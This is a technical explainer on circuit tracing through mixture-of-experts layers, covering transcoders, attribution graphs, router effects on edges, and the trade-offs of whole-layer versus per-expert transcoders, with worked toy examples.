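# Circuit tracing through mixture-of-experts layers with transcoders and attribution graphs

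## What circuit tracing replaces and what a routed expert layer computes

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model produced a particular output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies the steps of neural networks' internal computation. For a single prompt, the method produces a graph whose nodes are pieces of information that a person can inspect and label. Each arrow has a number for how much one piece contributed to a later piece or to the next word. Researchers developed the method on dense models, which use all their parameters for every word. Many large models instead have a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which much of the network consists of parallel sub-networks called experts. For each word, a small component called the router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores run. Few experiments have traced circuits through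 MoE layers, and the standard construction does not fit them without changes.

Both kinds of model are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back. Attention sublayers move information between token positions, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token. Circuit tracing relies on the fact that sublayers only add to the stream, so its value at any depth equals the token's embedding (its starting vector) plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers.

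### From neurons to transcoders

Most neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, respond to many unrelated things, which makes them poor nodes for such a graph. Researchers therefore train a dictionary of sparse units, called features, in the hope that each will respond to one concept. The older kind of dictionary, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. This shows what information is present at one point in the model, but not how an MLP turned the features before it into the features after it. Following that step with SAEs requires going through the neurons, and the resulting connection strengths hold for only one input.

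Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, worked out a way round this. Their transcoder is a wide, sparsely active network that learns to predict an MLP's output from the same MLP's input:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the input to the MLP, and each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A feature's row in $W_{enc}$ is its encoder direction, which it reads; its column in $W_{dec}$ is its decoder direction, which it writes in proportion to its activation. Training minimises

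$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term measures how poorly the transcoder reproduces the MLP's output. The second penalizes total activation, which drives most features to zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The dictionaries are large. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models.

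This gives a simple rule for how one feature affects another. If an earlier feature has activation $a_s$ and decoder $d_s$, and a later feature on the same token has encoder $e_t$, the direct contribution is $a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$. Only the activation depends on the prompt, so an analyst can study the dot product from the weights alone, without running any text. Dunefsky and colleagues did so for a feature in GPT-2 small by multiplying its encoder with the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of Polish and other European surnames.

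Transcoder features also have to be interpretable for the graph to be useful as an explanation. In a blind comparison on one layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 random SAE features. With samples this small, the result supports only the conclusion that the two kinds of features are about equally interpretable. The largest model they studied had 1.4 billion parameters.

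### The replacement model and its local version

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) turned this into a full procedure. It defines a replacement model, which is the original model with every MLP swapped for its transcoder and attention left unchanged. A replacement model runs on any text, but it drifts from the original because each transcoder is imperfect and the later ones also receive inputs that earlier ones have distorted. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude the easiest cases.

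A match of one in two is too loose a basis for explaining a particular output. For each prompt the analyst therefore builds a local replacement model. Hanna and Ameisen describe the steps plainly:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values.
2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder plus an error term, a constant vector equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's prediction.
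3. Hold the attention patterns (the weights with which each position draws on earlier positions) at their recorded values.
4. Hold the denominators of the normalisation steps at their recorded values too. Normalisation rescales the stream before each sublayer, and the denominator is the measure of overall size by which it divides.

On that prompt, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and every logit of the original exactly. This agreement is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the transcoders are accurate. A transcoder that always output zero would also pass, because the error term would contain the MLP's entire output. Agreement at one point also doesn't guarantee that the two models would respond to a change in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further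 away, and they use perturbation experiments to test how far the agreement extends.

The attribution graph records how values flow through the local replacement model. Its nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the features active at each position, the error terms, and the logits of the most likely next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones because the graph doesn't explain what produced them, so a large error node marks a gap in the explanation.

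Hanna and Ameisen traced how the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". The graph contains features for "accountant", a word the model has not yet produced. These feed both features that promote "accountant" and features that promote the article "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero, the model gave "an" a lower probability on prompts that called for it.

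### The edge formula

The same-token rule above needs one extension, because information can also travel between positions through attention. Let $J_{s\to t}$ stand for the frozen linear path from the place where source $s$ writes to the place where target $t$ reads. The edge is then

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \; d_s^{\top}\, J_{s\to t}\; e_t$$

that is, the source's activation, times the source's decoder carried along the frozen path and dotted with the target's encoder. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this factorised form for transcoders that each serve a single layer. For an embedding or an error node, the vector itself takes the place of $a_s d_s$. For a logit node, Hanna and Ameisen replace the encoder with the vector that reads out that token from the final stream, minus the average of all such vectors.

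The path $J$ is a sum over routes. At each layer, a contribution can stay in the residual stream unchanged or pass through an attention head, which multiplies it by the recorded attention weight and by the head's fixed matrix for copying information (its OV matrix). The sum excludes routes through other MLPs because those effects belong to edges that start at other features.

In a small example, features A and B are active on the same token. A has activation 2 and decoder (1, 0), B has activation 1 and decoder (0, 1), and a later feature has encoder (3, −1). If the contributions travel only through the residual stream, A's edge to the later feature is 2 × 3 = 6 and B's is 1 × (−1) = −1. Together they add (2, 1) to the stream, and the dot product of that vector with (3, −1) is 5, the sum of the two edges. If B were active on an earlier token instead, and an attention head copied its output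 to the later feature's token with an attention weight of 0.5 and no other change, B's edge would be −0.5.

That the edges add up in this way is the property called completeness, and it follows from two facts. The stream where the target reads is a sum of terms, one for each embedding, feature and error node upstream. And once the builder has frozen attention and normalisation, everything between those terms and the target's encoder is linear, so the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products:

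$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

The quantity $h_t$ is the target's pre-activation, its value before ReLU or a similar threshold applies. The decomposition requires error nodes to complete the list of sources and freezing to keep the terms from interacting. Transcoders with biases, such as those in the equations above, also add constants that belong to no feature, so the terms sum to $h_t$ only if these constants are included separately.

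Normalisation shows the interaction most simply. If A contributes the 2 and B the 1 in the vector (2, 1), the model divides the vector by its root mean square, 1.58, and A's component becomes 1.26. Without B, the vector is (2, 0), its root mean square is 1.41, and A's component becomes 1.41. A's contribution changes even though A does not, so no single number describes A's edge. Holding the denominator at 1.58 keeps A's component at 1.26 regardless of B. Attention has the same difficulty in a stronger form, because a head's output is an attention weight times the information it copies, and both factors depend on the stream. Freezing the weight turns the product into a constant times a variable.

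Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph cannot show why attention went where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but "National" has hardly any influence in it. They hypothesize that "National" acts mainly by steering attention, which the graph leaves out.

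A single backward pass computes all the edges into one target. The pass starts with the target's encoder as the gradient at the point where the target reads, and it stops at every frozen component. This produces a vector at each upstream location, and the edge from a source is the dot product of that vector with what the source wrote there. For the Qwen-3 models, this took Hanna and Ameisen between a few seconds and a minute or two per graph, with attribution limited to the 7,500 most influential features. The raw graphs can have millions of edges. Pruning with the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

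### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues did not use one independent transcoder per layer. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the stream at one layer and has a separate decoder for the MLP output at that layer and at each layer after it. The predicted output of layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over features from all layers up to $\ell$:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

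All the layers train together. An edge adds up what the source writes at every layer before the target's, with each part carried along its own frozen path. The graphs become shorter because one feature can replace several near-copies that would otherwise pass the same information from layer to layer.

Cross-layer transcoders take more compute to train because their decoders have more parameters than those of per-layer transcoders, by a factor of roughly half the number of layers in the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features takes about 210 hours on one H100 processor for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and that training one with 5 million features takes about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. They report that, with equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders do as well as per-layer ones or better, depending on the measure.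 The rest of the procedure is the same for both kinds, and the Qwen-3 graphs of Hanna and Ameisen use per-layer transcoders.

### What an MoE layer computes

In an MoE model the dense MLP gives way to a set of experts, each usually a smaller MLP with its own weights. For an input $x$ the layer first computes router scores, one per expert, by a linear map. It selects the $k$ experts with the highest scores, turns the scores into gate weights, runs the selected experts, and adds their outputs together in proportion to those weights:

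$$r(x) = W_r\,x + b, \qquad S(x) = \text{the } k \text{ experts with the highest } r_i(x)$$

$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{\,r_i(x)}}{\sum_{j\in S(x)} e^{\,r_j(x)}} \;\text{ for } i \in S(x), \qquad y(x) = E_{sh}(x) + \sum_{i\in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

The weights $g_i$ are a softmax over the selected scores, so they are positive and sum to one. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) writes the routed part of the layer this way. OpenAI's two open-weight models use the same gate; according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they have 128 and 32 experts per layer, respectively, run the top four for each token, and take the softmax over only those four. Gates differ between architectures. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), for example, gives a version with the softmax over all experts,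 in which the selected weights sum to less than one.

The term $E_{sh}$ is the shared expert, which runs on every token regardless of the router scores. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the layer sums the weighted routed outputs and then adds the shared output without a gate weight. Among the models compared in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), Gemma-4-26B-A4B runs one shared expert alongside 8 of its 128 routed experts, while Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b have no shared expert. For tracing purposes, a shared expert is an ordinary dense MLP, so the standard construction applies unchanged.

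Much else carries over. An MoE layer adds its output to the residual stream like any other sublayer, which is why *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) can decompose the final stream into contributions from single experts. Anything downstream of the layer can read the weighted output of each expert as one more term in the sum. The difficulty lies between the layer's input and its output, where a dense MLP has one kind of dependence on the input and a routed layer has three:

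- **Selection**, the set $S(x)$. It is discrete. Small changes in the input leave it alone until one of them exchanges an expert for another.
- **Gate weights**, the numbers $g_i(x)$. They vary smoothly with the scores as long as the selection stays the same.
- **Expert content**, the vectors $E_i(x)$ before weighting. Each expert has its own nonlinearity, just as a dense MLP has. An unselected expert also has a content for the given input, in the sense that one could compute it, but the model does not.

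### A toy layer

A small invented layer shows how the three interact. Its input comes from features A and B in the example above. A has activation 2 and decoder (1, 0), and B has activation 1 and decoder (0, 1), so $x = (2, 1)$. The layer has three experts and no shared one. The router's rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0) give scores of 2, 1 and 0.8, and the two experts with the highest scores run.

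A target feature in a later layer has an encoder that reads $x_1$ from expert 1's output, $3x_2$ from expert 2's and $-2x_1$ from expert 3's. A and B reach the target only through the experts, so the target's entire input comes from this layer. The toy model has linear experts and no normalisation, biases or transcoder error, so any remaining problem is due to routing.

Experts 1 and 2 have the highest scores. The softmax over their scores, 2 and 1, gives gate weights of 0.731 and 0.269. Expert 1 contributes 0.731 × 2 = 1.462 and expert 2 contributes 0.269 × 3 = 0.807. The target receives the sum, 2.269.

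Removing B changes the input to (2, 0). Expert 2's score falls from 1 to 0, below expert 3's 0.8, so expert 3 replaces it. The softmax over 2 and 0.8 gives weights of 0.769 and 0.231. Expert 1 contributes 1.537, expert 3 contributes 0.231 × (−4) = −0.926, and the target receives 0.611.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Target receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A and B active, x = (2, 1)** | | | | |
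| Router score | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | |
| Gate weight | 0.731 | 0.269 | not selected | |
| Content, as the target reads it | 2 | 3 | −4 (does not run) | |
| Weight × content | 1.462 | 0.807 | 0 | **2.269** |
| **B removed, x = (2, 0)** | | | | |
| Router score | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | |
| Gate weight | 0.769 | not selected | 0.231 | |
| Content, as the target reads it | 2 | 0 (does not run) | −4 | |
| Weight × content | 1.537 | 0 | −0.926 | **0.611** |

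The target falls by 1.658, about twice the 0.807 that expert 2 contributed, because removing B also changed the weights and brought in an expert whose contribution has the opposite sign.

Even while the selection stays put, the layer is not linear in its features. Double B's activation, so that the input is (2, 2). Experts 1 and 2 still run, now with equal scores and weights of 0.5 each, and the target receives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. Had the weights stayed at 0.731 and 0.269, it would have received only 3.076. B acts twice over: it enlarges what expert 2 writes, and it raises the weight on what expert 2 writes. The contribution is a product, and for a small change the product rule splits it into two parts,

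$$\mathrm{d}(g_i E_i) = g_i\,\mathrm{d}E_i + E_i\,\mathrm{d}g_i$$

of which the edge formula, with its single constant path from source to target, has room for one. The weight also links features to experts whose content ignores them. Expert 2 does not read $x_1$ at all, yet a stronger A raises expert 1's score and so shrinks expert 2's share. This is the problem of attention once more, with the gate weight in the place of the attention weight and the expert's output in the place of the copied information.

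Selection has no counterpart in attention, whose weights change gradually. If B fades out gradually, the target's input falls from 2.269 to 2.093 as B's activation drops from 1 to just above 0.8. At 0.8, experts 2 and 3 tie. Just below that, expert 3 runs in place of expert 2 and the target's input drops to 0.611, which accounts for nearly all of the total decrease. The input then stays at 0.611 until B reaches zero, because neither of the experts now running depends on B.

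At the point where expert $j$ replaces expert $i$, their scores are equal, so this gate gives them the same weight $g$ and the other experts' weights do not change. The output therefore jumps by $g\,(E_j(x) - E_i(x))$, which in the toy example is 0.231 × (−4 − 2.4), or about −1.48. The jump is zero only if the two experts would produce the same output, and there is little benefit in having two experts that do.

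Tran Huu and colleagues describe how the router divides the space of inputs into cells, one for each set of $k$ experts. The layer is smooth inside a cell and jumps at the borders. In gpt-oss-20b, which selects 4 of 32 experts, each layer can have up to 35,960 cells. The borders take up no volume, so an input hardly ever lies exactly on one. But circuit tracing is usually used to find out what would happen without a certain feature, and removing a feature moves the input by a finite step that can carry it across a border. In the toy, the selection margin, which is the difference between the scores of the selected expert 2 and the unselected expert 3, is 0.2. Losing a fifth of B's activation reduces this margin to zero. Expert 3's score also passes expert 2's once A's activation exceeds 2.5.

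Gradients do not show this. *ProbMoE* (2026) explains that standard training treats the selected set of experts as fixed and passes gradients to the router only through the weights of the experts in that set. The backward pass that computes an attribution graph also treats the set as fixed. At $x = (2, 1)$ it returns the slope inside the current cell, which would be the same whether expert 3 wrote +100 or −100.

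### Two decisions for the builder

Anyone building an attribution graph for an MoE model has to decide which units become its nodes. One option is to treat the whole layer as a dense MLP and train a single transcoder on its summed output. This produces the familiar kind of features, but the graph no longer shows which expert did what. A second option is to train one transcoder per expert, which keeps the experts separate but requires training many transcoders instead of one. A third is to skip transcoders and use the experts' neurons directly. This option has gained support since Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that in late layers around half of all feature activations come from features that closely copy a single neuron.

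The other decision is how to treat the router. In frozen routing, the builder holds both the selection and the gate weights at their recorded values, as is done with attention. This restores the linear path and the exact sums but leaves out the router's influence. In fixed selection, the same experts keep running while their weights respond to changes. In natural routing, both the selection and the weights respond, as they do in the model itself, so the jumps return. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows in two current models that swapping a single expert can trigger expert switches in later layers that derivatives fail to predict. The builder can also give the router scores their own nodes and trace what drives them.

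The choice of nodes limits the options for handling the router. If one transcoder replaces the whole layer, the replacement model has no router to freeze. The original model still has one, though, and it can affect the result when someone tests the graph by removing a feature from that model.

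## Replacing the whole expert layer with one transcoder

A whole-layer transcoder treats an MoE layer, including its router and experts, as one function from the layer's input vector to its summed output vector. It is trained using only these inputs and outputs. Of the possible choices of node, this one requires the fewest changes to the procedure used for dense models.

### Training procedure

The builder runs the original model on ordinary text, with the router working as usual, and records two vectors for every token. The first is the layer's input, normally taken after the normalisation step, in the form the router and experts receive. A transcoder can also use the residual stream from before that step, as do the two open cross-layer transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined. Its encoder is then on a different scale from the neurons' weights and needs correcting before the two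 are compared.

The second vector, the output, should be exactly what the layer adds to the residual stream, because the edge formula treats each decoder direction as a vector added to that stream. This is usually the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. Gemma 3, a dense model, normalises its MLP output before adding it, and the Gemma Scope transcoders released for it learn the normalised output.

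If the layer has a shared expert, the simplest option is to include its output in the sum. Another option is to train one transcoder on the shared expert, as for any dense MLP, and another on the routed part alone. The graph then separates shared from routed computation, but each layer needs a second dictionary. Together, the two transcoders have to cover the layer's full output, because any missing part goes into the error node.

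The usual loss is the squared error, often divided by the variance of the output:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_x \lVert y(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert y(x) - \bar{y}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average output over the training tokens. The fraction of variance unexplained is 0 for a perfect transcoder and 1 for one that always outputs $\bar{y}$. A low value doesn't guarantee that the model's predictions will stay similar when the transcoder replaces the expert layer.

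Sparsity can come from a penalty on total activation, as in the original transcoders, or from a rule that sets some activations to zero. A TopK transcoder keeps the $k$ largest feature activations on each token and zeroes the rest, so no penalty needs tuning. A JumpReLU transcoder gives each feature a learned threshold and zeroes any value below it. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK recipe, $k$ starts at 256 and falls to 32 between steps 1,500 and 10,000 of a 15,000-step run. Each step uses 32,768 tokens, for a total of about 490 million.

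A transcoder's width is harder to choose for an MoE layer than for a dense one. A dictionary of 262,144 features has about 26 features for each of the 10,240 neurons in a layer of the dense Gemma 3 4B. A layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an MoE model from Alibaba, has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, each with 512 neurons, for a total of 131,584. The same dictionary would have only about two features per neuron in that layer, although only 4,608 of them run on any one token.

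### Why existing graph code works

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that builds attribution graphs. It follows the procedure that Hanna and Ameisen describe, and no step uses the internals of the layer that the transcoder replaces. For an MoE layer, the edge formula and the exact sums stay the same, but the error term also includes any effects of routing that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

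The library also accepts TopK transcoders, according to a newsletter from Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing features and graphs. It still has to be able to load the MoE model itself. According to its documentation, *circuit-tracer* has a second backend that supports most models on Hugging Face but is experimental, slower and less memory-efficient.

### What happens to the router

The graph has no router node, but the router still influences the transcoder's encoder directions. In the toy layer, expert 2 runs when its score $x_2$ exceeds expert 3's score $0.4x_1$ (for positive $x_1$). A transcoder feature representing expert 2's contribution must activate under the same condition, so its encoder needs the direction (−0.4, 1), the difference between the two experts' router rows, even though expert 2 itself reads only the direction (0, 1).

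Feature A, with activation 2 and decoder (1, 0), therefore has an edge of −0.8 to this transcoder feature, and B has an edge of +1. The −0.8 comes entirely from competition between experts, but the graph does not show this. With frozen routing and separate experts, A would have no edge to expert 2's features. The whole-layer graph can thus contain some of the router's influence, but the reader cannot separate it from the experts' content using the graph alone.

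The condition is harder to express in a real layer. With 256 experts, any of 32,640 pairs could swap ranks, and a pair matters only when its two experts rank eighth and ninth, which depends on the other 254 scores. A single encoder direction cannot represent this, but it can approximate it if the router tends to select an expert exactly when the inputs that the expert's neurons respond to are present.

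A ReLU transcoder also cannot reproduce the layer's jumps at the border between two expert selections, because it is continuous. In the toy, the target's input drops from 2.093 to 0.611 when B falls below 0.8. Any continuous replacement must be off by at least 0.74, half of that drop, on one side of the border. Steep features can confine the error to a narrow band of inputs, but they take up space in the dictionary.

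TopK and JumpReLU transcoders are discontinuous. A JumpReLU feature goes straight from zero to its threshold, and under TopK one feature displaces another much as one expert displaces another. These transcoders can therefore reproduce a jump in principle, but they do so only if training places their switching points at the router's borders. A squared-error loss only weakly favors this where few training tokens lie near a border.

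### The layer 26 experiment

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained whole-layer transcoders on layer 26 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base to find out how much such a dictionary merely copies the experts' neurons. Their measure needs a definition of what a neuron reads and writes. Neurons in current models are gated: each takes two linear readings of the input and multiplies them, after passing one through a smooth nonlinearity $\sigma$:

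$$a_i = \sigma(w_i^{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_i^{up}\cdot x)$$

When the neuron is strongly active, it responds roughly to a single direction, $w_i^{up} + w_i^{gate}$ for positive activations and $w_i^{up} - w_i^{gate}$ for negative ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these directions its effective encoders and count the neuron as two units, one per sign. The neuron's output direction is its column in the expert's output matrix.

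A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both align closely with the same neuron, which in this experiment means a cosine similarity above 0.7. A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

They trained TopK transcoders with $k = 32$, using either the usual random initialisation or neuron initialisation. Neuron initialisation sets each encoder to the effective encoder of a randomly chosen neuron plus 10% noise, and each decoder to zero.

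| | Random initialisation | Neuron initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dictionary that is neuron features | 15.8% | 30.7% |
| Share of the layer's neurons represented | 25.6% | 44.0% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski do not state the width of these dictionaries, but they call 262,144 features typical for a model of this size. That is almost exactly two per neuron, one for each sign. At that width, a transcoder that learned perfectly could copy the layer neuron by neuron, which would reveal nothing new about it. The actual transcoders fell well short of copying the layer this way. By comparison, in the dense Gemma 3 4B, a dictionary with about three features per neuron had a match for 78% of the neurons in layer 22, though with $k = 64$.

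One reason for the shortfall is that a network trained to imitate another doesn't reliably recover the original's parts. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained gated MLPs to reproduce a dense layer of Gemma 3 4B. An MLP as wide as the layer recovered 72.6% of its neurons. One an eighth as wide recovered 0.9%, yet left only about 15% of the variance unexplained. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a transcoder has found the layer's own units.

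Under random initialisation, neuron features that fire rarely are also less likely to appear in the dictionary. Firing frequency predicts a feature's presence fairly well (an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance). A routed expert runs on only 8 of every 256 tokens on average, so its neurons have few chances to influence what the transcoder learns.

Routing may add a third obstacle, though the experiment did not isolate it. A feature that responds to the same input as a routed neuron will also fire on tokens where that neuron's expert does not run, and adding the neuron's output on those tokens would be wrong. Some features initialised from neurons kept their encoders aligned with the neuron, but their decoders never approached its output direction. This fits the routing explanation, but features that rarely fire and barely train would show the same pattern.

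### Whether such a transcoder adds anything

From these results, Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that a transcoder must be far wider than the layer it replaces to offer a real advantage. They advise against using fewer than four features per neuron, which they write practically rules out transcoders for MoE models. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, four features per neuron means about 526,000 features per layer. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, each with 2,048 numbers, so transcoders for all 40 layers would need about 86 billion parameters, compared with the model's 35 billion.

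Their evidence from dense models also casts doubt on the remaining features. They compared the local slopes of transcoders with those of the MLPs, which matters because circuit tracing relies on linear effects. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's matrix of slopes had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Neuron features also made up most of the features that reappeared when training started from a different random seed.

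However, some features that match no single neuron do seem useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red" and found three neurons with mixed meanings, one of which also responds to "transparent". Their transcoder had features that responded only to "red", and weighted combinations of four neurons approximated these features well. Transcoders also did much better than neurons on fixed two-word phrases such as "social security". For each of 1,500 phrases, they picked the best single unit and checked whether its strongest example contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases with Gemma 3 4B's transcoder features, none with its neurons, and 20.1% with the routed neurons of the MoE model Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Expert neurons thus appear more specific than dense ones, which supports the case against transcoders, but they still scored far below Gemma 3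 4B's transcoder features. The comparison did not include a transcoder for Gemma 4.

The advice for MoE models also rests on one layer of one model and on one kind of measurement. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not report the layer 26 transcoders' reconstruction error or their effect on the model's predictions, and they do not present an attribution graph. They also did not repeat the tests of slopes and seeds on that layer. The results show that a sizeable part of the dictionary duplicates neurons, but not whether the other 84%, or 69% with neuron initialisation, would help to explain a prompt.

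### Skip transcoders

A transcoder with 32 active features can only apply a linear map of rank 32 or less to small changes in its input, while the MLP's own map usually has a much higher rank. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, addressed this by adding a linear bypass:

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec}$$

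The bypass handles whatever part of the layer is close to linear, and the features handle the rest. In Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features and $k = 32$, substituting an ordinary transcoder raised the model's prediction loss by 1.23%, while a skip transcoder raised it by 0.73%. Skip transcoders had about equal or slightly better automated interpretability scores. All the models in the study were dense, with at most about 2 billion parameters.

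In an attribution graph, the bypass adds a linear route through each layer to the frozen path $J$, so the edges still add up. Paulo and colleagues expect skip transcoders to suit circuit analysis because of this linearity and their lower error, but they ran no circuit experiments. However, anything the bypass carries crosses the layer without passing through a node.

The benefit is likely to be smaller for an MoE layer, because $W_{skip}$ is one matrix for all tokens, whereas the layer's linear part depends on which experts the router selects. The matrix can learn what the shared expert does and what the routed experts have in common, but the sparse features must still represent the differences between experts.

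### Cross-layer transcoders and skipped steps

A cross-layer version is also possible. The model list in *circuit-tracer*'s documentation includes a cross-layer transcoder for the MoE model gpt-oss-20b but gives no figures on its quality. Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) lists no transcoders for that model, only sparse autoencoders on the residual stream.

Size is the first obstacle. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer on the 16-layer dense model Llama 3.2 1B. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 processors, and the stored activations filled about 20 terabytes before compression. A cross-layer transcoder for the 40-layer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with 262,144 features per layer, would need 820 decoder matrices with about 440 billion parameters in total.

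Routing creates a problem for cross-layer features that does not arise in dense models. A cross-layer feature reads the stream at one layer and writes a fixed direction into the summed output of a later layer, regardless of which experts run there. Suppose that the toy layer is layer 20, that B is already present at layer 5, and that layer 12 writes A. When A is 2, removing B lowers the target's input by 1.658. When A is 3, expert 3 outranks expert 2 (1.2 against 1), so expert 2 doesn't run and removing B changes nothing. A feature that reads B at layer 5 cannot depend on A, because layer 12 has not written it yet. The feature therefore writes the same amount in both cases, and features that read the stream later have to correct it. A per-layer transcoder at layer 20 reads A and B together, so it can respond to the combination.

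A general objection to cross-layer transcoders is that they can skip steps the model takes. Suppose layer 5 turns P into Q, and layer 20 turns Q into R. A single feature that reads P can write Q into the output of layer 5 and R into the output of layer 20. Both outputs are correct, but the graph shows an arrow straight from P to R. Removing Q from the original model would also remove R, but according to the graph, R would stay.

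Training encourages this shortcut. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it does not penalise a feature for having additional decoders. Some penalties multiply a feature's activation by the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. A feature with $n$ equally long decoders then incurs $\sqrt{n}$ times the penalty of a feature with one, while $n$ separate features would incur $n$ times the penalty. In an MoE model, the shortcut can also hide routing. If Q causes layer 20 to select a particular expert, a graph without the step from Q to R will not show this.

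Merging layers is often right because, as Draye and colleagues point out, similar features tend to recur across layers. If the later layers only strengthen a feature, merging them loses no intermediate step. To test whether layer 20 depends on layer 5 to produce R, an experimenter can block layer 5's output from reaching layer 20 and check whether R survives. If it does, the layers were working in parallel, and the merged feature is a fair description.

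Shabalin and Piotrowski found some support for the objection in two open cross-layer transcoders for dense models. The less a feature resembled a neuron, the more of its output went to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not follow the model's own computation. The evidence is indirect, because a feature for a concept that several layers build up together would also match no single neuron and write to many layers.

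A possible remedy is to penalize each layer's decoder separately, so that long-range writing no longer gets a smaller penalty. Jakob Hansen tried this informally on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

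## Training a separate transcoder for each expert

A per-expert transcoder learns to reproduce the output of one expert, while the model's own router still selects which experts run. Every feature in the attribution graph belongs to a known expert, but each transcoder trains on only the small part of the text routed to its expert.

### The layer equation and its edges

Expert $i$ gets a transcoder with its own encoder, decoder and biases. The replacement layer multiplies each selected transcoder's output by the gate weight that the router gave the expert:

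$$z^{i} = \phi(W^{i}_{enc}\,x + b^{i}_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}_i(x) = W^{i}_{dec}\,z^{i} + b^{i}_{dec}$$

$$\hat{y}(x) = \mathrm{TC}_{sh}(x) + \sum_{i\in S(x)} g_i(x)\,\mathrm{TC}_i(x)$$

Here $\phi$ is ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU, and $\mathrm{TC}_{sh}$ is the transcoder for the shared expert, if the layer has one. The selection $S(x)$ and the gate weights $g_i(x)$ come from the original router.

Suppose feature $m$ of expert $i$ has activation $z_{i,m}$, encoder $e_{i,m}$ and decoder $d_{i,m}$. With frozen routing, its incoming and outgoing edges are

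$$A_{s\to(i,m)} = a_s\,d_s^{\top} J\,e_{i,m}, \qquad A_{(i,m)\to t} = g_i\,z_{i,m}\,d_{i,m}^{\top} J\,e_t$$

Expert $i$'s gate weight appears only in the outgoing edge, because an expert receives the same input whatever its gate weight. If the source $s$ is a feature in an earlier MoE layer, the gate weight of that feature's expert multiplies $a_s$. Gemma 4 normalises the sum of the expert outputs, so $J$ must also include this normalisation, with its denominator frozen.

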